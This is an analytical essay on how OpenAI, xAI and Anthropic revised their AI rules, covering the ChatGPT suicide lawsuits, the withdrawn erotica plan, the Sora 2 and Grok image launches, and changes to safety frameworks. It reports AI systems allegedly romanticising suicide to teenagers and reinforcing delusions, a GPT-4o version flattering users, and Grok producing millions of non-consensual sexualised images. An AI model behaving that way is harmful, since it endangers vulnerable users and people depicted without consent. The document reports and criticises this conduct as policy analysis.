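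Regardless of what happened to Adam, OpenAI can also argue that the family's strict product liability claim should fail because courts have usually treated software as a service, not a product. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family calls ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The family also claims negligence, which would require them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

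At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their shared issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

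By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argued that its design choices were defects in a product.

The newest cases concern later versions of ChatGPT. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026, a year after Adam died. He alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If he is right, the problem remained after several rounds of changes.

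OpenAI had made some of those changes in response to the first lawsuits. It added parental controls in September 2025. In December it added Model Spec rules on self-harm and sexual role play for users aged 13 to 17, according to *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025).

### Adult content: a looser rule announced and withdrawn

The 2022 guidelines also required ChatGPT to refuse content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", with an exception for sex education and wellness. In May 2024, OpenAI grouped erotica with extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as unsuitable for a professional setting.

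The February 2025 Spec was more permissive, allowing erotica and gore in scientific, historical, news and creative contexts where they were appropriate. Sexual content involving minors was the only kind that OpenAI still prohibited in all circumstances. The change was limited, however. If a user asked for a steamy story about two people on a train, ChatGPT could write one but had to leave out the explicit parts.

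OpenAI also said publicly that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was looking for a way to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts" while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. This gave outsiders eight months to object before Altman announced anything.

In the meantime OpenAI made ChatGPT stricter out of concern for users' mental health. On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on X that this had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax the restrictions in most cases. OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, he said, on the principle of treating adult users like adults.

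In the announcement, Altman said that adults should be free to read erotica. This is mainly a question of values, and plenty of people who worry about AI would agree with him. He also said that OpenAI had mitigated the mental health problems, but he offered no data to support that factual claim.

Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, made this objection two weeks later in a New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About ‘Erotica’*. He recalled that in 2021 his team had found users of one customer's text-adventure game drawn into sexual role play, some of it involving children, and that the company had no good way to manage it. He doubted that OpenAI had solved the problems of 2025 and asked for evidence that it had, though he did not object to erotica itself.

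The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI published the estimates of suicidal planning mentioned above. It also reported that its newest model gave acceptable answers in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, which is useful evidence of improvement. But the figures on how many users were in distress covered only one period, so they could not show whether the number was falling, and OpenAI released them only after Altman had announced the looser rule.

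Other objections to the plan concerned children. Mark Cuban, an American investor, predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks and would steer their children to other chatbots. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, asked OpenAI to drop the plan. Answering the general criticism, Altman said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that it would still treat people in a mental health crisis differently from other users.

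In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software in ChatGPT to estimate whether a user is under 18. The estimate is based on factors such as the user's stated age, how old the account is, and when and how the person uses it. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for teenagers. Adults given those settings by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Age prediction can protect many teenagers who lie about their age, without requiring every adult to show ID, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

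Suppose a million people use the service and 100,000 of them are minors. At that error rate, 12,000 minors would get the adult settings. OpenAI could reduce this number by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but if that misclassified 10% of the adults, 90,000 of them would have to prove their age or accept a chatbot for teenagers.

Requiring proof of age from everyone who wants erotica would avoid most of these errors, and Altman promised erotica only to "verified" adults. But the company or its contractor would then hold records linking people's identities to an interest in sexual content. Some teenagers would also borrow a parent's account.

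Age checks cannot detect whether an adult is lonely, delusional or suicidal, which seems to have troubled OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing. According to The Wall Street Journal, they opposed the plan, and one warned that ChatGPT could turn into a "sexy suicide coach". Users who find a chatbot sexually attractive have one more reason to depend on it, and the people most likely to become dependent may well be over 18.

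OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to improve age prediction first. In early March it postponed the launch again to concentrate on other work. Later that month it shelved the feature without a new date. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI wanted more research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

In this case, iterative deployment worked better than the announcement suggested. OpenAI waited for a safeguard, found it inadequate, heard objections and did not loosen the rule. Commercial priorities also contributed, so it is hard to know how much the evidence influenced the decision. OpenAI should also have studied the risk before Altman declared it mitigated in October, but it only later decided that it needed to.

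### Eight states sue over safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

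They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about a harmful product. They allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of designing it to be agreeable and imitate human emotion so that users would become dependent on it. Separately, they allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

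The states say OpenAI presented a façade of safety, citing its app's age ratings, its non-profit origins, and a promise of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They add that some safeguards are easy to get around and that whistleblowers had warned the company about its products.

The plaintiffs in these suits have to prove different things from those in the Raine case. The states rely largely on consumer protection law, which bars companies from misleading customers. They can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it knew about ChatGPT, and generally do not have to show that the chatbot caused a particular death. Reassuring claims are therefore legally riskier for OpenAI than admissions of uncertainty.

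In its reply, OpenAI emphasised its existing protections, which it called "industry-leading", but conceded that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, two months earlier. The company also told the Associated Press that nearly nine in 10 teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

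These averages can hide the few teenagers in danger, just as average ratings can hide rare harms. The Raine family alleges that Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. If one teenager in 1,000 used it that much, average daily use would rise by only about 14 seconds.

The suits have a political side. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. That litigation gave the states a model, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. Levy notes that Meta then pressed its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI likewise says it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

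Florida had sued OpenAI in June over similar concerns, and California sued in November over the company's autonomous agents. The eight states also raise the subject of agents, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of them.

### What published rules do in court

Because OpenAI had published its rules, the Raine family's lawyers could argue that it had deliberately weakened them. They reproduced the 2022 guideline, compared it with later versions and showed when each change came in relation to events in Adam's life. This accusation would have been harder to make against a company that kept its rules private.

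Their argument is persuasive mostly because of the contrast with 2022. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with the rules of 2025, it would have had no strict rule to abandon, even though users in crisis would have been no safer. A lawyer might conclude that a company should start with permissive rules and never change them. This is a bad incentive, and it most hurts companies that start cautiously and plan to loosen their rules as they learn.

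Under California's Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of looking guilty. It should protect OpenAI's December 2025 rules for teenagers, at least in cases about earlier deaths. It does not cover the revisions of May 2024 and February 2025, which came before Adam died.

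The protection is also narrower for products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle's faulty gearbox, the California Supreme Court held that the protection does not apply to strict liability claims. So jurors may hear more about OpenAI's later improvements if the court decides that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service.

Keeping the rules private would not keep them out of court for long, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early stages can demand internal documents. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that even companies that win may first have to hand over material about their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. Secrecy would mostly keep the rules from researchers, journalists, parents, and families deciding whether they have a case.

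Publishing the rules also helps OpenAI as a defendant, because it can show that it forbade ChatGPT to encourage self-harm throughout the period. Ostrovsky made the same point in reporting the family's accusations. But a public rule can also look like a promise. If ChatGPT regularly broke the rule and OpenAI knew, the states can cite it as another unfounded safety claim.

There is little sign so far that litigation has stopped OpenAI from publishing. It released another version of the Model Spec on 27 October 2025, five days after the amended complaint. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained the company's reasons for the document and described it as containing public commitments, including some about how OpenAI trains and deploys its models. But OpenAI is only one company, and it had already published so much that stopping would have attracted attention, whereas a newer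 company might decide never to start publishing.

Lawsuits may also affect what companies write in their rules, even if the companies keep publishing them. The October 2025 version of the OpenAI Spec lists three goals: to "iteratively deploy" useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A company pursuing the third goal might prefer vague rules that nobody can prove it broke. Or it might change what it trains the model to do without updating the published text. Either would make the document less useful to outsiders and would be hard for them to detect.

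OpenAI's omissions have probably hurt it more than what it published. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed the February revision to outside feedback and continued research, and stressed intellectual freedom without "arbitrary restrictions". It announced a broad change of approach and did not need to explain every line. But the instruction never to leave a suicidal user had a respectable clinical justification. If OpenAI had published that reasoning in 2024, with tests of how ChatGPT behaved in long conversations, the family's lawyers would have found it much harder to offer their own account of OpenAI's motive.

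## Sora 2 and Grok: permissive launches tightened after harm

The rules for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got stricter after launch. Critics of iterative deployment mostly worry about rules that weaken. In late 2025 both products let users do things that their makers restricted within weeks. Most of the pressure came from people who were not using the products.

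### Sora's launch rules

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, by invitation only, in the United States and Canada. Users described a scene, and Sora turned it into a realistic video they could share. They could also submit a "cameo", a verified recording of themselves, so the app could put them into videos.

At launch, Sora was not supposed to show any real person who had not submitted a cameo, but it would show a character from a film or cartoon unless the copyright owner had opted out, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s latest Sora video generator needs approval before creating individuals* (2025). OpenAI's executives described videos of these characters as a form of fan expression.

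Sora 2's rule on depicting real people was much stricter than ChatGPT's, which since March had allowed pictures of public figures unless they opted out. Video may deceive people more easily than a still picture, but OpenAI could evidently build a product around prior consent when it wanted to.

Copyright owners who did not want their works used in Sora 2 had to opt out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, OpenAI reportedly contacted some of them just before the launch, but it would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works. Disney opted out, and users found that they could not make videos of Spider-Man or Darth Vader. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reported that other owners' characters soon appeared in videos, including a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. Talent agencies and studios advised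 their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew.

### Three weeks of corrections

In *Sora update #1*, posted on 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control", similar to the opt-in rule for people. Owners would be able to specify how Sora used their characters, or forbid it altogether. He also promised a share of revenue to owners who took part. He gave no date for either change beyond "soon", and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

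Two days later, OpenAI let people restrict what others could do with their cameos. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* (2025) quotes the announcement, which says that many people wanted to share their cameos widely without losing control of them.

The consent rule did not cover historical figures, so users made videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, and Bernice King, daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., publicly asked people to stop sending them AI videos of their fathers. On 16 October OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that the company had paused videos of him after users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI also said other estates could ask it to exclude the people they represent.

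Sora also reproduced the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, a living actor who had not submitted a cameo. He complained to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies. The company expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

King's family had found a gap in OpenAI's rule, whereas Cranston found that the company was not enforcing the rule it had. An outsider could have discovered the gap by reading the policy, but would have had to test the app to discover the poor enforcement.

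### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company needed to focus as demand for computing power grew, and that the research team would work on simulating the world to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and quotes an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". Industry sources quoted by Field (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* said Sora was also behind competing video models.

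None of these reasons concerns the rules. Stricter rules may have made the app less fun, but OpenAI did not cite that, so the closure is poor evidence for either side of the argument about the app's launch. OpenAI was still posting guidelines for Sora the day before, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app* (2026).

Civil society groups objected that OpenAI was leaving people without redress for harm that would continue after the closure. Users had already copied videos to other sites, and the people shown in them may now find it harder to get help from OpenAI.

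### Grok's image tools

xAI had long been more permissive than its competitors. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026). Its terms of service nonetheless prohibited sexual images of people without their consent. On paper, xAI already had a strict rule against what was about to happen.

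Grok's safety team may have been too small to enforce the rules. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month.

On 29 December, X, the social media platform that xAI owns, began letting users alter real photographs with Grok. Users could ask the chatbot's public account to put a stranger in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

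### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, analysed 525,000 of the images. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and classified 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Its definition included images of people in underwear or swimwear, in sexual positions, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

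The two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH's total also includes images of men and children. Almost two million of the images it counted showed women, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The agreement matters because CCDH is not a neutral party. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and his appeal against the suit's dismissal was still pending in January 2026.

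CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. The research group AI Forensics studied more than 20,000 Grok images and identified by hand 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. The same share of CCDH's 4.6 million images would be about 7,000. Even the lower figure is appalling, though the two groups covered different days and counted different things.

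Both headline totals count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in dozens of them. CCDH also did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, and some users asked for pictures of themselves. The caveat about consent does not apply to the pictures of children, who cannot consent.

### What X and xAI restricted

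In early January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot itself wrote the post, so readers could not be sure that the company had committed to a fix.

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but placed no new limits on what paying users could create.

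On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The ban would apply in every country and to all users, including paying ones. xAI would also stop users from generating such pictures where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. The restrictions therefore dealt with the most public part of the problem. A fake made in private can still reach a victim's school or employer, and is harder for researchers to find.

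### How quickly each company acted

| Product | Date | Change | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Sora | 3 October 2025 | OpenAI promises owners more control over characters | 3 |
| Sora | 5 October 2025 | People can limit how others use their cameos | 5 |
| Sora | 16 October 2025 | OpenAI pauses videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 |
| Sora | 20 October 2025 | OpenAI announces stronger safeguards for voices and likenesses | 20 |
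| Grok | 8 January 2026 | X limits image creation to paying users | 10 |
| Grok | 14 January 2026 | X bars edits of real people into revealing clothing | 16 |

The day count for Grok starts with the launch of the editing feature on 29 December. Counting from Spicy Mode in August would make xAI look much slower.

Altman told Sora's users to expect "some missteps" and promised to fix them quickly. Whether quick fixes are enough depends on how fast harm accumulates. CCDH estimated that Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so even a fix that took three days would have let through about 800,000. X was also slow to remove images, and 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

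OpenAI heard about Sora 2 mostly from people with lawyers, agents or a union. With Grok, victims complained first, then researchers published counts and regulators demanded explanations. One woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself that she had not given permission. X's usage figures still looked good, and on 6 January its head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the platform's history without mentioning the images. OpenAI had also drawn the wrong conclusion from engagement in April 2025, but its staff had to look for the fault, while X was publishing the evidence on its own site.

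Regulators probably sped up the changes to Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X introduced its first restriction on 8 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X introduced a second restriction two days later. Other governments were also applying pressure by then, so Ofcom was not solely responsible.

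### What regulators did next

Ofcom is investigating whether X broke the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. A company with this duty cannot use the launch itself as its risk assessment.

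Ofcom continued its investigation after the January restrictions. It called them "a welcome development" but wanted to know what had gone wrong, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It then had researchers test X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices.

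Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as it stood on 14 October. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age checks, and X had fixed this at once. Ofcom then dropped the duties specific to children from the investigation, which now covers only illegal content. That still includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom has not yet issued provisional findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

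The European Commission had not decided its case by early December either. It is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess.

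On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" tools, AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or of children. Providers may not put such systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). For this kind of harm, the ban rules out releasing a product first and adding safeguards later.

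Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing ones. The new ban also has an enforcement gap. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for applying it. But the ban does more than restate X's old duties, because it also covers companies that make AI systems without running a large social network.

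Thirty-five US attorneys general wrote to xAI about the images. State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* reports that they acknowledged the company's recent restrictions but blamed product choices such as Spicy Mode. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states accuse it of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users.

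X replied that sexual images of children have "no place on X or in Grok". It blamed people who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly once they found ways to misuse the tool. That account describes January poorly, since a plain request for a bikini was often enough then, though it better fits some later abuse that relied on published guides to getting around the restrictions.

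### Did anyone need the release to learn this?

OpenAI could have predicted most of the trouble over characters. On launch day the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits, as The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2* (2025) reports. The company had already faced a similar, smaller dispute in March over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. It also contacted copyright owners before the launch, which suggests it expected some of them to object.

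ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025) takes the harsher view that OpenAI provoked the controversy for publicity and always expected to retreat. Sora became a hit within days, which is consistent with that view but equally consistent with an honest mistake. Altman wrote that the company had discussed the issue a lot before launch, and that with a product out it could "do more than just theorize".

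He did report some real discoveries. People made far more videos than OpenAI expected, often for tiny audiences, which upset its plans for paying for the service. Some copyright owners liked the idea of fan videos but wanted control over the details. OpenAI could have learned what copyright owners wanted by asking more studios beforehand. It is hard to learn how people will use a service without users, but OpenAI would have learned this just as well if it had required permission for every character.

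The need to learn from release provides almost no justification for Grok's launch. An app for undressing women in photographs had appeared by 2019, and governments had been trying to restrict such tools ever since. xAI knew enough about the danger to forbid such images in its terms. It could have tested its safeguards by entering the same short requests that users later typed, using pictures of invented adults or volunteers. Testing for sexual images of children is harder, because making them is a crime even for a tester. But if a system undresses any adult on request, that is reason enough to hold back the feature without testing it on children.

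X argued that criminals had misused a product with adequate safeguards, not that it had needed to learn from the release. OpenAI did appeal to learning, and its launch was more defensible because a cartoon character can't be harmed and its owner can be paid.

### People who never used the product

Users of a new product accept some risk in return for something they want. *Collateral Damage* (Privacy International, 2026) points out that the women in Grok's pictures had often done no more than post an ordinary photograph online. Some had not posted one at all. Harrison Dupré describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which abusers allegedly used one teenager's school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Other plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from photographs taken when they were children, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson,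 2026).

The objection is about consent and who benefited, as well as the amount of harm. xAI learned where its safeguards failed, X got record traffic, and users got the pictures they had asked for. The women in those pictures got no benefit, and nobody had asked for their consent. If a company could learn the same thing by testing with volunteers, it has no excuse for exposing people who never agreed to the risk.

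Bystanders have more protection from cars than they have had from Grok. Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and few people want to ban cars, so a defender of iterative deployment can fairly answer that all useful technology harms bystanders. But governments set safety standards for cars before they go on sale, and drivers have to carry insurance that pays the people they injure. Grok's victims have had to sue over harm that is difficult to reverse.

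Abusers already had other tools, but Grok probably added to the abuse rather than just moving it. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok produced about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work than pictures. Grok was free at first, required no skill, and delivered the images to a public audience.

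The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* reports that the attorneys general asked X to let all its users control whether Grok may edit their content. This would help people with accounts, but not a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph. Sora's launch rule barred real people from appearing without a verified cameo, which protected even those who had never heard of the product. The rule did not always work, as Cranston discovered, but OpenAI had published it three months before X launched its editing feature, and xAI could have copied it.

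### Whether the tightening restored trust

Disney opted out of Sora at launch, but later agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella to it and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Sora's closure ended that partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The deal shows that a large company was satisfied with the terms it could negotiate, but it is little evidence of how well the changes served families and performers without Disney's bargaining power. The app also closed before anyone could see whether the new safeguards would last.

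The evidence on Grok is mostly bad. In June 2026, five months after xAI announced its restrictions, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that SpaceX put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

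X and xAI have since presented themselves as opponents of the abuse. In July xAI sued a user it accused of making sexual images of children with Grok. It also reports suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. But the center says more than 90% of xAI's reports have been useless because the company almost always leaves out key information.

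## Safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic: revising promises made in advance

OpenAI and xAI tightened their rules on images and video because people complained. Complaints about a biological weapon would come too late, so safety frameworks rely on promises made in advance. The company promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or stop.

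OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could respond to less careful rivals. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause.

### What a promise to stop is worth

A promise to stop if safeguards are not ready changes what a company does only when the company would rather continue. A company in that position has an expensive model it cannot sell and competitors who are catching up, so it has strong reasons to decide that the threshold was badly chosen. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, made this point to Anthropic's staff in an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), writing that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable".

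Other people also act on the promise in the meantime. A researcher may take a job at the company because of it, and a legislator may decide that a law can wait. If the company later revises the promise, neither can get that time back.

Ordinary use provides little evidence for revising a safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accepts that past deployments provide information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

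The case for flexibility is that a company may promise the wrong thing. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well. If it didn't, staff may spend their time on a safeguard that no longer matters much, or meet the letter of a requirement they think is pointless. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

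Outsiders have good reason to keep some of the presumption against loosening commitments. The company knows more than they do about whether a commitment has become useless, but it also benefits from deciding that it has. Under the presumption, the company has to justify the change, since it holds the information.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

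The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until adequate safeguards have been specified.

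In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
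- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards a lot. Suppose they stop 99% of serious attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, although nine times as many attempts on its model would succeed as before.

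The condition on overall risk is stricter, but how strict depends on whether the same attacks work on both models. If every attack that works on OpenAI's model also works on the rival's, loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds no risk, because the attacker could already succeed with the rival's model. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models has a 10.9% chance of success before OpenAI loosens its safeguards and an 18.1% chance after. OpenAI would make this assessment itself, probably with a model waiting for release. The only condition outsiders could easily check is whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change.

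In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) found that experts were divided. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months before OpenAI did. Anthropic's applied even if a rival was only about to reach a dangerous capability, while OpenAI's requires the rival to have released something. OpenAI also published its clause beforehand, which told everyone when its promise might not hold.

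Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously limited itself to "medium". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. A highly capable model could already qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough.

### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under the framework. It would instead address it through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI would no longer test models for this risk before release, and would look for misuse afterwards.

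The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly. Propaganda is old, its effects build up slowly, and it is hard to know how many votes a chatbot has changed. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the decision was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and less clear-cut than help with weapons.

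Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at several policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children.

Her worry soon looked reasonable, because nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Tests of persuasion might not have caught the flattery, since a model can agree with people too readily without being good at changing their minds. But the harm built up gradually, one person at a time, and the new criteria largely exclude harm of that kind.

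Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, a change OpenAI had not mentioned in its announcement. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as biology papers. Testers can use it to find out what a determined expert could get from a model. A model that seems harmless before fine-tuning may be harmful afterward, as the Middlebury researchers had shown when they trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

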